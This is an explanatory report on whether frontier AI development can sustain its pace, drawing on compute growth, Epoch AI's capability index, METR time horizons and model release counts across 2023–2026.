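# Whether frontier AI development can be sustained at high intensity over time

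## What does it mean to sustain a high pace of AI development?

Frontier AI development is the building of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The few companies that do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Since 2023 they have rapidly increased their computing power, spending, staff and number of releases. People disagree about whether they can keep doing so, and often frame the question as a choice between a marathon and a sprint. That choice is less clear than it sounds, because "pace" can mean at least three different quantities and a sprint can end either in exhaustion or in much faster development.

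### How a frontier model comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run the model on billions or trillions of examples, gradually adjusting its internal numbers until it has a broad grasp of the material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

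The result is a base model, which developers then refine. They may train it further on chosen examples from one field. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then add filters, web access and other tools, release the system to customers or keep it for their own staff, and keep updating it. According to the same report, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

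One pretraining run can lead to several releases, because a company can keep refining the same base model and publishing the results. A company can also use a finished model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, and outsiders know little about such use. Since January 2025, more of the improvement has come from training after pretraining and from inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses to work on an answer. Counting only large pretraining runs would now miss a good part of the effort.

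### What the two main yardsticks measure

Researchers test models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. Most benchmarks wear out within a few years or even months, because the best models come to solve nearly everything in them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join many short-lived tests into one long scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The core is one equation:

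score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model two units above it scores about 88%. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark still get comparable values, because other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

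Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, but say they chose it for simplicity. In their data, Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Epoch AI adds that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates the index. More fundamentally, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the steps on the scale are equal only because the statistical model makes them so, much as with IQ. If that is right, a straight line on the chart does not prove that ability grows by equal amounts, and a bend in the line is less informative than it looks.

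Hours are a more natural unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures what it calls a model's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task took people, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

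The result describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These figures are rough. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the mix of tasks often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), argues that the slope over many years matters far more than any one model's value. That seems right, though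 most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so the most recent part of the slope is the least certain.

Measured horizons also depend on the kind of work the tasks represent. The same author puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than for software. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and claims that internal data from OpenAI and Google show both shorter horizons on real research work and slower growth in them. His growth comparison covers only June to October at one company, but unlike METR's suite, it is based on actual work.

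The two measures move closely together, and Ho and colleagues could predict time horizons fairly well from their capability scores. But both rely on tasks that a machine can grade, and developers can train models on such tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models, which is how poorly they predict the next piece of text. This needs no test tasks, but it would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

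### Effort, rate of progress and release cadence

Effort is what goes into development: computing power, money, and the work of people and AI systems. The rate of progress is how much measured capability rises in a year. Release cadence is how often a developer, or the whole field, publishes a new model. The three often rise together, which is probably why people run them together, but they can come apart. Take an invented company with a constant staff, and three different second years it might have:

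| | Training compute (units) | Index points gained | Models published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 12 | 2 |
| Year 2, with more releases | 100 | 12 | 6 |
| Year 2, with more compute | 500 | 12 | 2 |
| Year 2, with better methods | 100 | 18 | 2 |

A company that used to wait for a six-point improvement before each release can release more often simply by publishing its intermediate versions, each two points better than the last. It can also use much more compute to achieve the same yearly gain. If a researcher finds a more efficient way to train, progress speeds up even though the computing bill and the number of releases stay flat.

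More frequent releases can look like faster progress. When the company releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months behind its laboratory. Releasing every two months cuts the average lag to one month. During the switch, the public models catch up by two months of work, about two index points in this example, and then improve at the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reduces the risk of mistaking this catch-up for acceleration by drawing straight lines between record-setting releases in one version of its analysis.

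### Why a steady pace needs growing inputs

The row with 500 units of compute roughly describes the normal state of the field, even though it looks like a failure. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. In recent years, the best capability scores have risen roughly linearly, so each gain of similar size has come with a multiplication of compute.

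If training compute grows fivefold each year, it reaches 625 times its starting level after four years and nearly ten million times after ten. With fourfold growth, it reaches 256 times its starting level after four years and about one million times after ten. Investment in AI development has grown more slowly, by a factor of two to three a year on Epoch AI's figures, because chips improve and training runs have become longer. Four more years at that rate would still multiply investment by 16 to 81.

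So "sustained" refers to continued growth rather than a constant high level. A company that froze its budget at a record high would still be working at great intensity, but its spending would fall below the growth trend, and its progress would probably slow.

Better methods can partly make up for slower growth in compute. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same result with less computation. If compute grows fivefold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If the supply of chips allowed compute only to double, methods would have to become 7.5 times as efficient to produce the same growth. That might be hard, since Epoch AI points to some evidence that finding better methods itself takes a lot of compute.

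Here, sustained effort means effort and the rate of progress both stay near their recent trend for many years. A short burst is a period of fast progress that cannot last in its present form, because its inputs run out, its gains could be made only once, or much faster automated progress replaces it.

### Four futures

Epoch AI names three credible reasons why AI development might depart from its trend before 2030: investor sentiment or tight regulation could change how society steers it, inputs such as chips and energy could run short, or the way AI is made could change, for example through substantial automation of research. Sorted by cause, there are then four possible futures, one for each of these reasons and one in which none of them occurs.

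1. Continuation: effort and progress stay near trend for about a decade.
2. Input limits: chips, power, data or money run short, and progress slows.
3. Automated acceleration: AI systems take over much of the research, and the fast period turns into a much faster one.
4. Deliberate slowdown: developers or governments hold progress back on purpose, usually so that safety work can keep up, a policy known as pacing.

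Governments and international bodies have published similar scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gives no probabilities and concludes that the evidence rules out none of them. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, uses three trajectories, called slowed, continued and taken off. It leaves out any policy intervention by the British government because officials are meant to test their policies against the scenarios. Both sets sort futures mainly by speed, but the cause of a slowdown matters as much as the slowdown itself when judging whether a pace can last.

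Continuation is the hardest to confirm. Each year, a similar multiplication of compute would bring a similar gain, new data centres would arrive on time, and revenue would be enough to pay for the next ones. But a few such years would be weak evidence. METR notes about its own curves that the left half of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

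If input limits are approaching, the inputs should falter before capability does. Data centres would open late, budgets would shrink, or the largest training run would be no bigger than last year's. If compute instead stays on trend but yields smaller gains in benchmark scores, that would suggest that methods are reaching their limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found little public evidence of this, and found compelling only the weaker claim that scaling is becoming harder to carry out. One-time gains make these trends harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning for reasoning began with a small share of training compute and could grow very fast for a while, but Hobbs and colleagues expected this growth to slow by 2026, once its compute use approached the total available.

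Automated acceleration would appear as progress that outpaces growth in compute and staff. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss signs that would appear earlier. Narayanan argues that the outside world limits the speed of AI because systems must learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Cotra thinks companies might get very far with simulated environments and their own internal use. They agree that it would help to see whether skills from games and code transfer to messy tasks, and whether AI companies begin to let their systems lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums. Narayanan said that seeing companies give their systems this authority would substantially change his views.

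Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his scenarios of rapid AI progress, moved his baseline for an intelligence explosion to 2027 after a METR report on accelerating AI research in November 2026. Mowshowitz thought people had revised their views too much.

A deliberate slowdown differs from a shortage because it leaves chips and money unused. Public statements help identify a slowdown, but a delayed release alone does not, since a company can hold back one model while training its successor. Better evidence would be training runs that a developer had the chips and money for but chose not to start.

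People who call the present pace of AI development a short burst may expect it either to slow as inputs run short or to accelerate as AI research is automated. These outcomes call for opposite preparations. A shortage of inputs would give safety researchers and lawmakers years they did not expect, though investors in data centres may lose a great deal of money. Automated research may leave the same researchers and lawmakers only months to act. One outcome could also follow the other. GO-Science expects that the real future could move from one scenario to another. An automated acceleration, for example, might run into a chip shortage or frighten governments into a deliberate slowdown they had previously declined to consider.

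## Has AI capability risen steadily or in bursts?

Public measures show one clear change of pace since 2023. At some point in 2024, the best AI models began to improve two to three times as fast as before, and they kept to roughly that rate for about two years. Two years of steady improvement look like a sustained effort, but if a single new training method caused the change, progress may slow again once developers have exhausted that method.

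### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted competing curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted later models' results. Two were the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon, which Epoch AI put on a logarithmic scale so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. Epoch AI built the other two with the same kind of statistical model as the ECI. One combines mathematics tests ranging from competition problems to research-level questions. The other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data.

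The choice of models can create or hide an acceleration, so Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways:

- only models that beat every earlier score,
- only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,
- the best score available on each calendar day,
- the same daily series, with sloping lines between records in place of sudden steps.

It then compared eight curves. The simplest is a straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time. Another uses two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and one for all other models. This allows both a sudden jump and a change of slope. A third is a line that can bend at one date. The remaining five curve upwards, some more sharply than others. The most extreme is the hyperbola y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀ and represents a "singularity".

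Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only, used it to predict scores over the next six months, and measured the error. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that follows the past closely but predicts badly does poorly on this test.

Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. But several upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not pin down a precise growth rate. It also remains unclear whether progress sped up once, as two straight lines would imply, or keeps speeding up, as a curve would. The two-line fit also has some benefit of hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning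 models had done well when it chose which trends to compare. Testing on later data does not remove that advantage.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, and it means that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

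### What the index shows since 2024

In a later analysis using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The trend for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. At that release date, the faster trend line starts nearly 5 points above the slower one, a jump that equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

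However, the split is less clear in Epoch AI's own table. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and 13 months later the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 127.6. Over the next 11 months, non-reasoning models gained another 10 points, or about 11 points a year. Models without reasoning were therefore improving at nearly the new pace, and the acceleration may have begun a few months before reasoning models appeared. An earlier Epoch AI analysis also placed the break in April 2024, when it found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90%. It found that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

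The flat year after GPT-4 is uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130, and if the true score was near 121, there was no flat year. When Epoch AI extended the series back to December 2021, it found gains of about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it, although it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The later analysis starts at GPT-4, which was unusually strong for its time, and starting a trend line at a high point makes it less steep.

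Over shorter periods, progress on the index has been quite uneven. The following rates come from dividing the gain between record-setting models by the time between their releases:

| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 6.0 | 23 |
| o1, December 2024 | o3, April 2025 | 4.4 | 13 |
| o3, April 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 3.2 | 7 |
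| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 11.4 | 21 |

Some of this variation is noise, since the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone is 6 points wide. A straight line fits the two years well but fits most individual half-years badly. Data from the middle of 2025 alone could have led someone to conclude that progress had fallen back to its old rate, and data from the next six months that it was accelerating sharply.

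### Why the starting date changes the answer

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is even more sensitive to the period chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table applies each rate to a model with a five-hour horizon to show how quickly these differences compound.

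| Start of the fitted period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. An early date averages over years in which developers trained models by different methods. A late date captures the current method but leaves so few models in the fit that one weak model at the beginning or one strong model at the end can change the slope substantially. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin uses a doubling time of four months since mid-2024, between METR's two faster estimates.

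The tasks used to measure AI time horizons may also have affected how fast the horizons appeared to grow. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and rises nearly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range roughly between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, which may account for some of the rapid growth in that period but cannot explain why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

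The longest horizons are hard to measure because there are few long tasks. The new suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, so a handful of tasks determine the horizon of a model that solves most of the suite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or ten months of progress at the fastest of METR's rates and two years at the slowest. METR introduced its 16-hour warning when it added an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview.

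More long tasks would solve only part of this problem. A team can split a month-long project into pieces, which is almost impossible with an hour of debugging. An AI system that reliably does week-long tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by handing out the parts, and its measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching gain in underlying skill. But dividing a large project well is itself difficult, and a junior programmer who can finish a week's task alone is usually not ready to direct a year's work.

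### Were 2024 and 2025 a one-time gain?

The case for a one-time gain begins with the small share of training compute that early reasoning models used for reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 100 units to 109. Another tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. The first increase adds only 9% to total compute, while the third multiplies it by more than five. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget.

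Longer reasoning has a similar limit. A model that writes out ten times as many steps solves more problems, but each answer costs roughly ten times as much. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this increase in inference compute has driven most of the recent gains. If so, progress should soon return to its pre-2024 rate.

Models would keep what they had gained. A horizon that doubles every 3.5 months doubles nearly seven times in two years, compared with about three and a half times at the old seven-month rate. Horizons would end up about ten times as long as the old trend implied, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate, and would then grow at that rate again. On a chart, this would look like a step between two parallel lines.

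Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes Ord's argument. Wiblin also concludes that inference scaling mattered less than people had believed. He cites an article by Anders Cairns Woodruff arguing that AI has not become more capable by becoming less affordable.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* provides more direct evidence by testing how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers when it cannot reason in writing ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought). The paper estimates that the model's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that models have improved mainly by thinking for longer.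 It is weaker evidence against the argument about reinforcement learning, which could have built some of these skills into the model during training.

The one-time-gain argument is also a problem for people who expect a lasting slowdown. If developers gained two years of progress without increasing their compute faster than before, progress depends less on compute than those people assumed. Reinforcement learning may have been a lucky find that nobody will repeat, or one of a series of such finds. The chart covers only one such find, so we can't tell from it which is true.

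### Did progress slow down in 2026?

Between December 2025 and June 2026, the best score in Epoch AI's index rose by 7.4 points, a rate of 15 points a year. This does not show the slowdown that some observers expected early in the year, when they guessed that growth in time horizons would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. No model beat the record set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the data ended on 1 September, which left the record two to three points below the trend line. That gap is well within the normal scatter, and the data do not yet include GPT-6 Astra.

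The best available figure for the autumn comes from OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. A company's own version of an index deserves less trust than a public one, and the difference from Epoch AI's 14 points is too small to count as an acceleration, but the figure does not suggest a slowdown.

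The sceptics have a little more support from horizons at 80% reliability. In the METR data that Metavert lists, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 in December and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. For the same models, the 80% horizon rose from 49 minutes to 66 and then only 70. The newer models were much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but only slightly better at reliably finishing shorter ones. However, the 95% interval for the 70-minute figure runs from 27 to 170 minutes, and METR (2026) thinks 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher. Three models over three months are also too few to establish a change of trend.

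OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how well agents did on research tasks inside the company. In March 2026, they completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The higher success rate on tasks twice as long implies that the time horizon on this work more than doubled in seven months, if the tasks stayed similar. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they hand to agents. Naam found slower growth when measuring the horizon at 80% success. The two findings can both be right, since agents can become more capable without becoming much more dependable.

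METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

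The guess that progress would slow looks wrong for 2026, at least for work that a computer can check. The prediction for 2027 remains open. For work that depends on judgement, there is no comparable data going back to 2023, so nobody can say whether progress has been steady or in bursts.

### How one strong model can look like a new trend

People's impressions of AI have changed far more abruptly than ECI scores. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and described them as a powerful alien tool two months later. Wiblin credits the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5. But that model scored 150.0 on the ECI, three points below Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out six days earlier.

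His explanation is that models had gradually become less likely to fail at each step of a long job, until handing over the whole job was quicker than doing it oneself. This gradual change can feel sudden, because at some point the tool goes from being a nuisance to being useful. If a job has 50 steps and a model fails at 4% of them, it finishes the whole job about 13% of the time. Halving the failure rate to 2% raises this to 36%, and halving it again to 1% raises it to 61%.

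Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in the spring of 2026, was harder to assess. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd notes that it made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Outside estimates put it at around 161 on Epoch AI's scale, close to the existing trend. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. But a reader pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores, so the two figures do not independently confirm or contradict each other.

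Even if the jump was real, it might not have started a new trend. At 14 points a year, six months of progress is 7 points. A developer that gains those 7 points in two months appears to be moving at 42 points a year. If it then releases nothing better for four months, it is back on the old trend line.

Todd considers four explanations. First, the result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the index. Second, the company could have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring forward gains that it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Third, the model could have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, in which case agent benchmarks might keep accelerating. Fourth, AI tools could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the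 company was now advancing three times as fast.

He finds the first two most plausible. Epoch AI's later table partly supports the idea of catching up. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.5 points while the field's record rose by 9.4, so about a quarter of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors.

Public models may no longer show how fast capability is rising, though. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but thinks unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025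 as they did before.

If so, the acceleration should eventually show up in the public index. Epoch AI's trend line puts a record-setting model in mid-November 2026 at about 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. If records started on that line and rose at twice the trend rate, they would rise above the interval in about six months.

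## Are new models coming out faster, and does that mean faster progress?

The large developers launch models much more often than they did in 2023. But new models have set a record ECI score six or seven times a year since 2024, with no clear increase in that rate. Many of the extra launches come from companies that are still behind the leader, so release dates are a poor guide to the rate of progress.

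### How many models has each company launched?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and two smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. These could count as one release or three. The table below applies two counting rules to the dates Epoch AI lists for the models in its index.

The first number in each cell counts the days on which a company launched at least one full-size model. It leaves out models sold as smaller or faster versions (mini, nano, Flash, Fast, Lite, Haiku, Instant), the older GPT-3.5 line, and the free Gemma and gpt-oss lines. Meta's two Llama 4 models, dated one day apart, count as one launch. The number in brackets includes every listed model.

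| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 1 January to 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (4) | 7 (10) | 8 (17) | 4 (11) |
| Anthropic | 2 (3) | 3 (6) | 5 (7) | 7 (7) |
| Google | 2 (4) | 2 (9) | 5 (13) | 1 (7) |
| Meta | 2 (8) | 4 (7) | 1 (2) | 3 (3) |
| xAI | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 2 (4) | 4 (4) |
| DeepSeek | 1 (3) | 2 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (3) |
| All six | 9 (22) | 19 (36) | 26 (48) | 21 (35) |

At the 2026 rate, a full year would produce about 34 full-size launches, or 57 models of all sizes. Both totals have grown every year, so counting small models hardly changes the overall trend, but it does change comparisons between companies. In 2025, OpenAI had less than twice as many full-size launches as Anthropic but more than twice as many models.

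The list is incomplete because Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. Anthropic's first Claude and xAI's first Grok are missing, which makes the growth since 2023 look somewhat steeper than it was. The list also ends in mid-August, and at least four more notable models had come out by late November: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

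### Have only some companies sped up?

In June 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that only Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models faster, as one would expect if AI had begun to help them build AI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested this claim with its own count and found that Anthropic's yearly release rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek showed no sustained acceleration. But the analysis leaves out xAI and counts no Meta releases in the previous year, although Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark under 8 April 2026.

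The dates in the table support the claim about Anthropic. Its average gap between full-size launches fell from 112 days in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI's gap fell from 79 days to 45 and then rose to 53. xAI launched twice as many full-size models in seven and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025, and Meta launched three after a year without any.

Google's launch count depends heavily on model names. Its only full-size launch of 2026 in the table is Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rule excludes Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google's best model in the list, which scores 2.5 points higher. Across all model sizes, Google had 12 launch days in 2025 and 6 by mid-August 2026, a slightly slower rate. Yet the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote in a headline that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence" with Gemini 4 Neon, which brought only a small gain.

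A rule that ignores names avoids this problem. It counts a launch only if the new model beats everything the same company released before:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 1 January to 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 4 | 3 |

OpenAI's release rate is almost constant by this count. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek have sped up, and so has Meta after its weak 2025. Mollick's claim therefore seems half right at best. Release rates don't show whether AI is speeding up the research, since a company could use AI to make larger improvements rather than more frequent ones.

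The field as a whole appears to speed up more than any one company does. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counts flagship launches by seven companies and finds that the average gap between launches fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of this drop comes from more companies launching models. If one company launches a model every 40 days, eight such companies together launch one every five days without any of them changing pace. Segreto also suspects that part of the speed-up within companies was a one-time change, when they stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship.

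Many of these launches do not raise the best available score. Only 4 of the 21 full-size launches in 2026 set an ECI record, compared with 7 of 26 in 2025 and 6 of 19 in 2024. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek account for 9 of the 21, but none of these companies has held the record since GPT-4 came out. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026.

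### More steps or bigger steps?

The yearly gain in the best score is the number of new records multiplied by the average gain per record. Two periods with almost equal gains show how hard it is to separate these two factors. In the July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scored 142.7 and its GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) scored 154.7, a gain of 12 points. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in early September 2026, a further gain of 12.3 points.

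| | o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 359 days | 266 days |
| Points gained | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Launch days with a new record | 7 | 5 |
| Average step per launch day | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Average time between these days | 51 days | 53 days |

By this count, records came equally often in both periods and the steps grew by almost half.

Counting the records differently reverses the result. Companies sometimes launched two models on the same day that both beat the old record, as OpenAI did with o4-mini and o3 in April 2025 and with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December. Counting such models separately gives nine records in the first period, with an average step of 1.3 points.

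The second period then has seven records, or nine under a more generous count. The generous count adds Claude Opus 4.6, whose score beat the old record in the July edition but not in September's, and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out shortly before Astra and may have beaten Claude Fable 5. With nine records, the average step is 1.4 points, about the same as before, and records arrive every 30 days instead of every 40.

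The same data can show larger steps at a constant frequency or equal steps at a higher frequency. Neither reading is wrong, but neither should carry much weight, because the points gained per year do not depend on how they are divided into steps.

By that measure, the rate of progress rose from 12 to 17 points a year, but most of the difference comes from the choice of end points. In the September edition, o1 was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line, GPT-5.2 Pro was almost exactly on it, and Astra's 167 is about 1.7 points above it. The line rises by 14 points a year throughout.

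Recalculation also distorts comparisons between models. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven benchmarks had just been added by early July. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 161.0 in the July edition to 162.5 in September, although the model had not changed. The step to Astra is therefore 6 points from the July score but 4.5 from the September score, a 1.5-point difference due to recalculation.

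Whether a launch sets a record also depends on the index used. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, so the launch set no record there. But Astra matched that score at about 40% of the cost per task, an improvement that neither a count of launches nor a list of top scores would show.

The next known record rose by much more. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, about seven points above Astra. That is a bigger step than either of the first two reasoning models made, and it lies at the upper edge of the range Epoch AI had projected. One launch cannot establish a new trend, and the next recalculation may change the model's score. But the launch came after an ordinary gap of about two months, so counting only launches would miss the size of the jump.

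### How long does the best model stay the best?

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. In July 2026, Epoch AI found that the 17 later leaders had held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead among them was o1's, at 98 days.

Leads became much shorter when rivals caught up with GPT-4 in early 2024, but they have shown no clear trend since. The three top models in the spring of 2024 led for 40, 34 and 38 days. Two years later, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro led for 49 and 47 days. Claude Fable 5 then led for about twelve weeks in the summer of 2026, longer than any model since o1.

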